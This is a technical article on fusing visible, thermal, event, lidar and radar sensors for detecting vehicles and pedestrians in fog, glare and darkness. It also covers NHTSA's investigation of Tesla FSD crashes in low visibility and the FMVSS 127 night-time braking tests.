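where X is a camera's features at that cell and F the joined result. MMPedestron instead estimates one confidence between 0 and 1 for each whole sensor, as does Cho and colleagues' network for each camera. A single value cannot rely on the visible camera under a street lamp and on the thermal camera in the dark beyond it.

On low-light street scenes, learned weights and a second module raised MMPedestron's average precision with fused visible and thermal images from 61.7 to 68.9. But the same network scored 68.4 with thermal images alone, so the visible camera added half a point.

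Shi and colleagues tested camera weighting on damaged images. They simulated ten faults in the visible camera, such as haze, blur and glare, and nine in the thermal camera, such as dead pixels and ghosting, and applied them to both cameras at random strengths. The fused detector's score fell from 82.8 on clean images to 40.5. Weighting each camera by its estimated damage raised the score to 45.1, and using separate weights for each region of the image raised it to 47.9. Adjusting the layers that join the cameras to suit the kind and severity of damage raised it to between 57.7 and 61.3, still more than 20 points below the score on clean images.

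It also barely helped with misaligned images, because each image looks normal on its own. Restoring the damaged images before detection helped less than adjusting the network and took about a third of a second per image pair on the graphics card used, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 9 m.

### Seeing Through Fog

The best-known attempt to fuse sensors in real fog is *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019). The team drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland with a pair of visible cameras, a gated NIR camera, a thermal camera, two lidars and a radar. Fog was rare even on these winter drives. They labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog and 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 m).

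The network has separate branches for visible, gated, lidar and radar data and passes features between them at several stages. Thermal images were recorded but not fused. Because the dataset contained so little fog, the network was trained only on clear weather, by day and night, and tested on the other weather conditions.

Entropy, a measure of how varied the values in a patch of data are, determines the weighting. The software divides each sensor's data into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, counts how often each of 256 levels occurs and computes

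H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of pixels at each level. If all 256 pixels differ, H is 8 bits. If fog squeezes them evenly into five grey levels, H is 2.3 bits, and a blank patch has 0. The network uses these values to strengthen features from varied regions and weaken those from flat ones. During training it also dropped sensors at random, so that it learned to work without any one of them.

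The table gives AP for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels.

| Method | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Gated camera only | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| All four, joined at the input | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| All four, joined just before the boxes | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 |
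| All four, features exchanged, no entropy | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 |
| All four, features exchanged, with entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

In dense fog, simple fusion scored about nine points lower than the visible camera alone, because the networks had learned in clear weather to rely on lidar, and fog scattered the lidar's pulses back. The entropy method avoided this and scored 3 points higher than the visible camera. On the easiest cars, though, the visible camera alone scored slightly higher than the entropy method. The 9.69-point margin in dense fog that Bijelic and colleagues emphasise is the entropy method's lead over another fusion method on those cars.

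Fog may still impair detection even though the visible camera's score held steady. Bijelic and colleagues point out that the foggy scenes were simpler, with fewer cars hidden behind others. They also scored only cars, which have lights and reflectors. Entropy increases with noise as well as detail. A black patch in which sensor noise spreads evenly over 16 grey levels has 4 bits of entropy, more than the foggy patch with five real grey levels.

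### Five kinds of sensor on the same drives

Cho and colleagues' DSERT-RoLL dataset, published in 2026, allows a broader comparison. It contains about 22,000 labelled frames from visible, event and thermal cameras, lidar and 4D radar (which also measures height), all recorded on the same drives. The table shows AP for detecting vehicles in 2D images at 50% overlap. The single-camera results all come from the same detector, while the last column comes from a different network that fuses all three cameras.

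| Condition | Visible | Event | Thermal | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 81.9 | 65.6 | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| Fog | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 93.7 |
| Light rain | 91.5 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 96.3 |
| Heavy rain | 73.6 | 64.4 | 77.8 | 82.3 |
| Light snow | 65.1 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 81.6 |
| Heavy snow | 13.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 16.6 |
| Normal light | 77.8 | 69.3 | 66.1 | 82.1 |
| Low light | 72.7 | 53.9 | 76.7 | 82.6 |
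| Overexposed | 85.1 | 57.2 | 84.9 | 94.9 |
| High contrast | 79.5 | 69.4 | 86.2 | 93.5 |

Fusion had the highest score in every row. In fog the three cameras scored within 3 points of each other, although by the event rule an event camera should lose objects sooner than a visible one in thick fog. The fog was probably not very thick. Cho and colleagues classed a drive as foggy if the area was under an official weather advisory and distant objects looked dim, and they did not measure visibility. The choice of detector matters as much as the choice of camera, since a second detector scored 73.0 on the visible images in fog, ten points below the first. Every camera did poorly in heavy snow, and combining all three hardly helped.

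For detection in three dimensions, the network has to place a box of the right size at the right spot on the road. Cho and colleagues' network divides the space ahead into small cubes and uses lidar and radar to propose boxes. It then finds where each occupied cube would appear in each camera's image, collects features around that point and uses them to refine the boxes. These are the AP scores for vehicles as they added sensors:

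| Sensors | Clear | Fog | Heavy snow | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 82.90 | 65.67 | 54.14 | 86.10 |
| Lidar, visible | 84.67 | 66.14 | 59.43 | 87.41 |
| Lidar, radar | 88.26 | 67.41 | 69.96 | 88.73 |
| Lidar, radar, visible | 88.35 | 67.38 | 70.26 | 91.04 |
| Lidar, radar, visible, event | 88.70 | 71.45 | 71.64 | 91.43 |
| Lidar, radar, visible, thermal | 89.48 | 71.00 | 71.32 | 92.20 |
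| All five | 90.30 | 71.42 | 72.94 | 92.65 |

In fog, adding the visible camera to lidar and radar made no difference. Adding event data to those three sensors gained 4.1 points and adding thermal images gained 3.6, but adding both was no better than adding event data alone. The 0.45-point difference between event data and thermal images is far too small to rank them. The largest gain in the table, almost 16 points, came from adding radar in heavy snow.

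The fog scores come from 608 test frames, which is about a minute of driving at the visible camera's 10 images a second if the frames are consecutive. None of the frames contains a pedestrian, so the scores cannot show how much the fifth sensor would help detect people. The density of the fog is also unknown. The choice of network made a bigger difference than the extra sensors did, with three published lidar detectors scoring between 43.8 and 59.5 in the same fog.

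The network probably relies mostly on lidar and radar and makes little use of its cameras. When Cho and colleagues added errors of 5 cm and 5° to the sensors' recorded positions and angles, the fog score fell only from 71.42 to 68.46, which they take as a sign of robustness. But an error of 5° moves a point 28 m away by 2.4 m, more than the width of a car, so the network must often have collected camera features from the wrong place. Only lidar and radar can propose boxes, so the network cannot detect a pedestrian whom both miss, even if the thermal camera shows them clearly.

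### A thermal camera behind the windscreen

Jobert, Delubac and colleagues at the sensor maker Lynred and the glass maker Saint-Gobain put a thermal and a visible camera behind the windscreen to reduce parallax (*Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024). They drilled a hole in the glass next to the visible camera's opening and sealed it with a one-inch window that lets most thermal radiation through. The thermal camera kept 84% of its response with the window in place.

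The two cameras have different views by design. The visible camera has a wide lens for nearby objects within the headlamps' reach, and the thermal camera has a 32° lens for distant ones. Their views therefore overlap only in the middle of the scene. At 10 m, the thermal view reaches 2.9 m to either side, so a pedestrian stepping off the kerb may appear only in the visible image.

The raindrop tests show a clear benefit. A drop on the glass acts as a small lens for visible light and blurs the image, but it blocks thermal radiation, which only dims the thermal image. When the drop was larger than about 3 mm, the visible detector's confidence in a pedestrian fell below the team's 80% threshold, while the thermal detector's confidence did not change. Even a 6 mm drop reduced the thermal camera's response by only about 10%.

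In range trials, a thermal detector kept its average confidence above 80% out to 90 m with 320 × 240 pixels and out to 140 m with 640 × 480. Lighting made no significant difference. A person at those distances is about 10 to 15 pixels tall, so a pedestrian nine or ten pixels tall may still be detectable. Both ranges exceed the calculated 46 m a car needs to stop from 60 km/h.

The developers ran these trials themselves, with a handful of people. A network's average confidence also does not measure the share of pedestrians it finds. The developers tested each camera separately, and their only support for fusing the two in fog is an example image of deep winter fog in which both cameras had lost contrast.

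Arbez and colleagues published the LYNRED image collection in 2026, and it has become a test of whether fused detectors work on data they weren't trained on. Shi and colleagues ran their fused detector on it without retraining. The unmodified network scored 32.2, compared with 82.8 on images from the collection it was trained on, and their method raised the 32.2 to 35.9. A carmaker that changes its cameras or sells cars in a new country would probably have to retrain its detector.

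### When fusion does worse than one camera

A fused network can lean on one sensor because training rewards only the right answer, whichever sensor supplied it. Let t and v be the strength of a pedestrian's signal in the thermal and visible images, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the network has learned

z = 5t + v − 3, confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With both signals at full strength, the confidence is 0.95. It falls to 0.88 without the visible image, so testers would not notice a problem at night. Without the thermal image it falls to 0.12, and the software discards a pedestrian that an ordinary visible-light detector would have found.

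When one camera fails, a network that combines visible and thermal images can do worse than one built for the surviving camera alone. Li, Jia and colleagues found this on low-light street scenes. ICAFusion, a visible-thermal network, scored 63.4 with only thermal images but 1.0 with only visible ones, while detectors designed for visible images alone scored between 43 and 54. *RTFDNet* (2026) reports that leading visible-thermal networks that label every pixel often have the same problem.

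Detectors can be trained to handle the loss of a sensor. During training, MMPedestron drops a sensor at random with a probability of 30%, and Li, Jia and colleagues split 60% of their image pairs into separate visible and thermal examples. Their network then scored 57.5 on the visible images alone. Bie and colleagues' detector also handles missing cameras. *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion* (2026) keeps two complete branches and joins them late, so engineers can improve either branch with images from a single camera. Its tests reduced one image's contrast to zero, which is closer to what fog does than removing the image.

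Adding a working sensor can also make detection worse. In Cho and colleagues' flat-image tests in light rain, adding the visible camera to event and thermal cameras reduced the AP for bicycles from 81.5 to 7.6. In low light, the same addition reduced it from 73.8 to 9.9. The test set contains only 214 bicycles, so a few missed riders may account for these drops, but such misses would still be dangerous on the road.

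Adding sensors did not always improve pedestrian detection in low light. The thermal camera alone scored 49.5, visible and thermal together 44.4, and all three cameras 71.5. In three-dimensional detection, a lidar detector scored 33.6, while the network with all five sensors scored 25.4.

### What two sensors miss together

Suppose one sensor misses 10% of pedestrians and another misses 5%. If the misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of encounters. Now suppose that dense fog accounts for 3% of encounters and defeats both sensors every time. The rest of the first sensor's misses, 7 in every 97 fog-free encounters, and the rest of the second's, 2 in every 97, can still be independent. Both then miss

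0.03 + 0.97 × (0.07/0.97) × (0.02/0.97) = 3.1%

of pedestrians, six times as many, although neither sensor has become any worse. This is a common-cause failure.

The sum applies when the software reports a pedestrian if either sensor detects one. If the software requires both sensors to agree, it misses every pedestrian that either sensor misses, which is 14.5% of them if the misses are independent. Requiring agreement removes false alarms, such as the people on advertising posters that Jobert and colleagues' visible detector took for pedestrians, so a carmaker has to trade missed pedestrians against false alarms.

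In practice, the detectors' misses are not independent, even without fog. By Liu and colleagues' counts from the KAIST recordings, the visible detector missed 67% of pedestrians at night and the thermal detector missed 44%. If those misses were independent, 29% of pedestrians would have gone undetected by both, but the actual share was 38%. By day, the share was also 38%, compared with an expected 26%. Distant and partly hidden pedestrians are hard to detect with any camera, and both detectors were trained on the same recordings.

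The shared causes differ from pair to pair. The table combines the measurements above with the physics of fog and darkness.

| Pair | What can defeat both | What usually spares one |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and event | Fog, smoke, roads with no light, a dirty windscreen | Motion blur spares the event camera |
| Visible and NIR, including gated | Dense fog | Darkness spares a NIR camera with its own lamp |
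| Visible and lidar | Dense fog | Darkness spares lidar |
| Visible and thermal | Fog with large droplets, heavy snow | Darkness and cool smoke spare the thermal camera, and thermal crossover spares the visible one |
| Thermal and lidar | Fog with large droplets | Fog with small droplets spares the thermal camera |
| Any camera and radar | A pedestrian hidden behind a vehicle | Fog and darkness spare radar |

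Sensor placement also affects reliability. Two cameras behind the same patch of windscreen have little parallax, but one splash of mud can cover both. A camera in the grille is harder to align with one behind the windscreen, but the two are less likely to fail together.

Radar shares the fewest causes of failure with the cameras, but it is also the weakest at detecting people. On Cho and colleagues' recordings, no radar-only detector scored above 8 for pedestrians in any condition, and radar has particular trouble with objects that stand still. Still, adding a weak sensor that fails for different reasons can reduce misses more than adding a strong one that fails for the same reasons. If the earlier pair is joined by a third sensor that misses only 5% of pedestrians but also fails in dense fog, all three together still miss 3.0%. If the third sensor instead misses 60% of pedestrians regardless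 of the weather, the figure falls to 1.9%.

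## Can a car rely on visible cameras alone in low visibility?

Tesla, the American electric-car maker, assumes that visible cameras are enough, even in low visibility. In mid-2021 it began removing the forward radar from its cars, and its driver-assistance software now detects the road ahead with cameras only. Tesla sells the most advanced version, Full Self-Driving (FSD), to car owners as FSD (Supervised). Despite its name, this is level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must keep watching the road. When Tesla dropped the radar, it also introduced degradation detection, software meant to recognise when the camera images have become too poor and warn the driver in time.

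### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation (PE24031) in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility with Tesla's FSD running. By 18 March 2026 the count had grown to nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. That day NHTSA upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. After this step the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall, usually within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Electrek is a trade site that has criticised the camera-only design for years.

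The crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

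The fatal crash, in which a Tesla struck a pedestrian, happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. It later told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though an earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it. By Tesla's analysis, the update would not have affected the other six. NHTSA has doubts about both the original and the updated software, did not know in March which cars had received the update, and is examining six more incidents.

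A warning just before impact comes too late for the driver to stop. If a driver takes two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, a car at 100 km/h covers 56 m in that time and another 55 m while braking hard on a dry road, 111 m in all. When a camera loses the car ahead in fog or dust, that car is usually much closer than 111 m. The warning therefore has to depend on how far the camera can see, not on whether it has just lost something.

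The crashes reflect how both the driver and the car performed. In thick fog or dust, the driver may have seen no more than the cameras did. In glare, a driver who was watching the road may have seen better than the cameras by lowering the sun visor or moving their head. NHTSA suspects that some drivers did not realise that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to step in.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

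NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the emails, tests and data behind it. Electrek infers in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar catches what cameras miss. This is plausible, but the document is not public, and its title doesn't show whether it is a test result or one engineer's argument. NHTSA's description carries more weight because Tesla had already given the agency the document.

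NHTSA is also asking Tesla how "direct photon-counting" works, which cars can use it and whether it would have helped in each crash. Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that this technique eliminates the harm that glare does to its cameras. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep a presentation about the technique secret.

NHTSA's most useful request for judging the design is for the distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the fog density or visibility where Tesla knows it. These distances are inputs to the stopping formula. The agency also asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured stretch of road after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

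Several of NHTSA's requests are about what drivers believe. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the change. Tesla may have had a defensible reason, because people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. NHTSA also lists 15 public statements, including a post in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. A level 2 system depends on a driver who expects it to fail, and drivers will be slower to take over if they believe such a post.

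Tesla asked for more time to answer NHTSA in August, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for the answers on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the details of each crash to 23 September. The detection distances were still due on 12 August. No decision in the case was public by early December 2026.

### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar makes the car less safe because it adds more noise than information. Radar can make position estimates worse if its readings are combined poorly with the camera's. For example, if a camera locates the car ahead to within 0.3 m sideways and a radar to within 0.9 m, with independent errors, averaging the two positions gives an error of 0.47 m, which is worse than the camera alone. The best method weights each sensor by the inverse of its squared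 error, here 90% camera and 10% radar, and gives an error of 0.28 m. Even with this method, the radar adds almost nothing in clear weather.

Suppose glare raises the camera's error to 1.8 m. Recalculating the weights gives a combined error of 0.8 m, less than half the camera's, while keeping the clear-weather weights gives 1.6 m. So a radar is worth having in poor visibility, but only if the software detects that the camera has become less accurate. Musk's argument does apply to crude fusion, and some networks in the fusion tests did worse with an extra sensor.

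Ordinary automotive radar also produces conflicts with the camera, because it measures height poorly or not at all. A stopped lorry and a bridge over the road are both large, stationary reflectors. If the radar detects one and the camera shows a clear lane, the software must either brake for bridges or risk driving into lorries. Radar that measures height resolves much of this, as Musk conceded in messages published by Electrek, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. It is now widely available, so this part of the case for cameras alone depends on the hardware of 2021.

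Even a good radar would help more with some of the crashes than with others. Radar detects vehicles ahead most easily, and FSD lost track of vehicles ahead. Radar would help less with the crash that killed a pedestrian, because it is weak at detecting people.

Supporters of cameras also point out that people drive with their eyes, which use the same light as a visible camera. This shows that visible light carries enough information for a careful driver, and a computer never gets tired or distracted. But fog removes contrast for the eye and the camera at the same rate, so the comparison only supports driving at speeds that are safe for people. Nobody can drive safely at 100 km/h when the MOR is 50 m, and careful drivers slow down.

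If a cheap system prevents 20% of crashes and an expensive one 30%, the cheap one prevents more in total once more than one and a half times as many cars have it. A carmaker can reasonably make this cost argument against lidar and thermal cameras, which remain costly. The argument is weak against radar, because Tesla itself put radar in mass-market cars until 2021.

Tesla also has data from millions of cars, which encounter more fog and glare than any test fleet could. That could be a large advantage, since training on fog recovered most of the loss in Panwar and colleagues' simulated scenes. But training cannot recover contrast that the camera never recorded. Missed pedestrians are also hard to identify in data from only one kind of sensor. Bouzoulas and colleagues could label people their visible camera had barely recorded because they had a thermal camera beside it. Tesla has to infer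 a missed pedestrian from the driver braking or from a crash.

Tesla's crash records also have gaps. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying the relevant crashes, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. In a letter of June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleged serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety data and cited former data labellers who said they had watched videos of repeated failures, including a crash into a concrete wall. The labellers' accounts are anecdotes passed on by a critic, so they are weaker evidence than Tesla's own admission about its crash records.

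### Would counting photons help?

The name "direct photon-counting" suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed image. With a low sun in view, ordinary processing may compress a pedestrian in the shade into a few dark grey levels, and raw measurements would preserve more of the difference. But a pixel saturated by glare can't record any difference. Light scattered by a dirty windscreen also reduces contrast and adds noise before the sensor counts any photons.

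Counting light more finely than 256 grey levels should help little in fog. The earlier pedestrian, 40 m away at an MOR of 50 m, differs from the wall behind by about 2%. If a pixel at full brightness holds 10,000 electrons, each of 256 evenly spaced grey levels spans about 39 electrons, while the random variation is about 100 electrons. Because this variation is larger than a grey level, finer counting adds almost nothing. Tesla's public claim concerned only glare, and there is no physical reason to extend it to fog or dust.

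### Slowing down

Slowing down is the best argument for relying on cameras, because it works with any sensor. The stopping formula, solved for speed, gives the fastest safe speed for a given detection distance d:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The table assumes the same half-second delay as before, with deceleration of 7 m/s² for hard braking on a dry road and 2.94 m/s² for braking limited by friction on a slippery road.

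| Detection distance | Safe speed, dry road | Safe speed, slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 25 m | 56 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 100 m | 123 km/h | 82 km/h |

A camera-only car that kept to these speeds could stop for anything stationary that it detected. To keep to them, its software must correctly estimate the current detection distance, but NHTSA's central finding is that Tesla's software often failed to recognise poor visibility at all.

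Fog banks and dust clouds also arrive quickly. If a car's cameras will reach only 25 m inside a bank, the car must slow to 56 km/h before entering it. Slowing from 100 km/h at a firm but tolerable 3 m/s² takes 88 m, so the software has to recognise the bank at least 88 m before the car reaches it. Glare can appear suddenly when the road bends or a tunnel ends, although a car could predict it from its map, its heading and the position of the sun.

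On a fast road, a car that slows down risks being hit from behind. A driver doing 100 km/h closes on a car doing 30 km/h at 19 m/s. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver needs about 56 m to slow to the same speed, which is more than the visibility in fog with an MOR of 50 m. Bright rear fog lamps help, but in the thickest fog the car should leave the road or not set out.

Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that version 15 of Tesla's FSD, which reached some users in November 2026, should choose more appropriate speeds in bad weather. Whether those speeds are low enough depends on the detection distances that NHTSA has asked for.

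### What driverless operators carry

The slowing-down rule matters more when the car has no driver. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. These cars have no steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), and Tesla has presented them as camera-based. A passenger could not respond to a warning to take over, so the car itself must slow, pull over or stay parked.

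Other operators have chosen more sensors. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a sixth-generation system in 2024 with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, but listed no thermal camera. Zoox, owned by Amazon, puts thermal cameras on its robotaxis, together with visible cameras, lidar and radar. Zoox therefore has a better chance than Waymo of finding a pedestrian in an unlit street or in smoke, though a list of sensors does not show how well the software uses them.

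These companies have also accepted limits on the weather they drive in. When California's motor vehicle department let Waymo and its then rival Cruise carry the public in 2021, the permits covered rain and light fog. Zoox did not extend its driving in Las Vegas to light rain and night-time until 2024. The limits may be wider now, but they show that even companies with lidar and radar did not assume they could drive in any fog, which fits the fusion tests in dense fog.

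The strongest reason to add a second kind of sensor may be that it can reveal when the first is failing. If radar detects a vehicle 60 m ahead but the cameras detect nothing in the lane, the software has evidence that the cameras are failing, even if their images look normal. A camera-only car has to judge whether its images are reliable from the images alone. This is a better argument for radar than a few extra points of average precision in clear weather, because late recognition of camera failure was the fault NHTSA found in the crashes it reviewed.

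Any difference in safety between Tesla's customers and Waymo's robotaxis still shouldn't be attributed to the sensors. FSD (Supervised) works on almost any road with a driver who may or may not be paying attention, while robotaxis operate only in areas and conditions their operators have chosen.

### Smoke, flares and fire

Adding sensors has not prevented a different kind of failure, in which driverless cars interfere with police and other emergency services. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the cars' developers about a "clear pattern" of such interference. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, called this a functional insufficiency, refused to treat emergency scenes as rare "edge cases" and said the agency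 would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions. The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests that the details point to Waymo, which has the largest American robotaxi fleet.

If that is right, cars with cameras, lidar and radar made these mistakes. Flares and flashing lights are among the brightest things on a road, and a visible camera records them easily, especially at night, so the software probably misinterpreted them. Engineers could check the recordings to see whether it did or whether the sensors missed the lights.

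| What went wrong | Sign in the recordings | Probable example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors recorded too little | Nobody can find the object in the raw data | A vehicle ahead in thick dust | Another kind of sensor, or a lower speed |
| The detector missed what the sensors recorded | A person can find the object, but the software drew no box | A dim pedestrian who scores below the threshold | Training, or a lower threshold |
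| The software detected the object and misjudged it | The box is there and the car drives on | Flares laid across a lane | Training on emergency scenes, and better driving rules |
| The monitor did not recognise poor images | The images were poor for seconds before any alert | The crashes in glare, fog and dust | A better monitor, or a cross-check with radar |

Smoke belongs in more than one row because it hides whatever is behind it, which a thermal camera could partly remedy, and is also a sign that the car should not go on. A detector trained to detect vehicles and pedestrians may have no category for smoke. Lidar returns from smoke can look like a solid obstacle, or the software may delete them as noise and lose the evidence of the fire.

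Tesla's system also makes errors of understanding. In a separate investigation, NHTSA lists 58 incidents in which FSD broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights or driving against traffic, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Radar cannot tell red from green, so it would have made no difference in most of these cases. Defenders of cameras are right that much of the remaining work is in software, but their argument is weaker when they use it to dismiss the crashes in fog and dust, where the images were poor.

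### Nine crashes in how many miles?

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among more than three million cars requires knowing how many miles FSD covered in fog, dust and strong glare. Nine crashes would mean 0.9 per million miles if it covered 10 million miles in those conditions, or 0.09 if it covered 100 million. A comparison with human drivers would need their crash rate in the same conditions. If crashes occur independently, a count of nine is compatible with a true average from about four to 17, so even with the mileage known, the rate would be uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction.

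NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by model and by whether FSD, a simpler system or the driver was in control. It did not ask for mileage by weather or light, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate in fog. The figures would also not cover the fatal crash, which happened seven months before they begin.

The count is even less informative about darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that headlamps may be enough in ordinary darkness, as wipers may be in ordinary rain. The investigation may therefore exclude crashes with unseen pedestrians on dark roads in clear air, although the camera tests suggest that visible cameras miss the most people in these conditions.

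The number is also distorted because many drivers probably switch FSD off in fog, which keeps the count low without making the system safer. Some crashes are also reported late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had identified numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier.

Driver interventions can also fall overall without falling in fog. Tesla claims that version 15 cut critical driver interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea points out that the company does not give the starting figure. Suppose drivers had to intervene 100 times in a given distance before the update, including twice in fog, and four times afterwards. Two of those four could still be in fog. Tesla's claim would be true, but fog would be as dangerous as before and would account for half of the remaining interventions, despite making up a small share of the miles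 driven.

Tesla could work out much of the missing mileage itself. It could separate day from night by calculating the sun's height from the time and place of each trip. Fog is harder because it is patchy and weather stations are often kilometres from the road, but matching trips to station records would give a rough figure. Video from the cars could refine that figure, provided that the degradation detector isn't used to decide which images show fog.

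## How are cars tested for braking at night, and how do they do?

In a braking test on a closed track, the tester can set the light and speed and count every failure, which isn't possible with crash counts. Darkness matters most for pedestrians. In the United States, 77% of pedestrians killed in traffic die in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that required pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars.

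### The American rule

That rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which Congress ordered in a 2021 law. It covers cars, vans, pickups and small buses weighing up to 4,536 kg fully loaded, and large carmakers must meet it from 1 September 2029. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires pedestrian AEB to work at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests, the car must warn the driver, brake by itself and not touch the mannequin.

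The tester may choose any speed within the range for each scenario.

| Mannequin | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking in from the right, due to meet the right-hand part of the car's front | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult walking in from the right, due to meet the middle of the front | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult running in from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars on the right | 10–50 km/h | Day |
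| Adult standing in the lane, right of centre | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car in the same direction, right of centre | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

In the dark tests, the track has no street lamps and is lit to at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. The car has to pass with its low beams on and again with its high beams on, so a carmaker cannot rely on high beams, which drivers often have to dim. But every dark scenario puts the mannequin on the right, where American low beams point higher. An adult crossing from the left, whom low beams light worst, is tested only in daylight.

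In the crossing tests, the car has to predict where the mannequin is going. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must detect the mannequin from 28 m away, 1.7 seconds before the car would reach the mannequin's path. The mannequin, walking at 5 km/h, covers about 2.3 m in that time. If it would meet the middle of a 1.8 m wide car, it is still about 1.4 m outside the car's path when the system has to react. The test surface has very good grip, so a real car can brake harder and react slightly later.

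FMVSS 127 lets carmakers use any sensors, including visible cameras, radar, thermal cameras or a mixture, as long as the car avoids the mannequin. The test speeds suit visible cameras, because stopping from 73 km/h on a dry road takes about 40 m and low beams reach about 60 m. Stopping on a slippery road takes about 80 m, which is farther than low beams reach, but the tests use only dry surfaces. A thermal camera's extra range therefore gives a carmaker little advantage in these tests.

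A car fails NHTSA's test if it touches the mannequin even once. Carmakers asked NHTSA to pass any car that avoided the mannequin in five runs out of seven, and to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, but the agency refused both requests (Federal Register, 2024). Under the five-of-seven rule, a car with a one-in-five chance of hitting the mannequin on each run would pass about 85% of the time. NHTSA also set no limit on how many tests it may run on one car.

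The rule does much less to limit false alarms. Two tests check for needless braking by having the car drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars. The car fails if it brakes harder than the driver does by 0.25 g or more. A carmaker whose system struggles in the dark could lower its detector's confidence threshold until the car stops for every mannequin, and these two tests might not reveal the added false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that the increase was large for single images at night, so carmakers' concern about needless braking is reasonable, and NHTSA is now asking for data on it.

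### Darkness, but not fog or smoke

FMVSS 127 tests pedestrian braking in the dark but leaves out most other conditions in which cameras lose contrast.

| Condition | Braking for a vehicle ahead | Braking for a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, at least 2,000 lux | Tested, up to 100 km/h | Tested |
| Darkness, at most 0.2 lux | Not tested | Tested with low and high beams |
| Dusk and lit streets, between those levels | Not tested | Not tested |
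| Fog, smoke or ash that affects visibility | Excluded | Excluded |
| Rain or snow | Excluded | Excluded |
| Low sun almost straight ahead | Excluded | Excluded |

Tests of braking for vehicles ahead take place only in daylight, which leaves a gap because only about 51% of fatal rear-end crashes involving light vehicles happen then. The tests would not include an unlit trailer across a dark lane, for example.

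As written, the eCFR text requires cars to brake for pedestrians only under the test conditions, so a car that did not brake for pedestrians in fog would not obviously break the rule. It also requires a warning light when the system detects a malfunction or reduces its own performance below the standard. This covers a sensor blocked by mud. Whether it covers fog is debatable, because the performance requirements do not apply in fog. Even if it does, the light would not come on in a car that fails to recognise the fog, as in some of the Tesla crashes.

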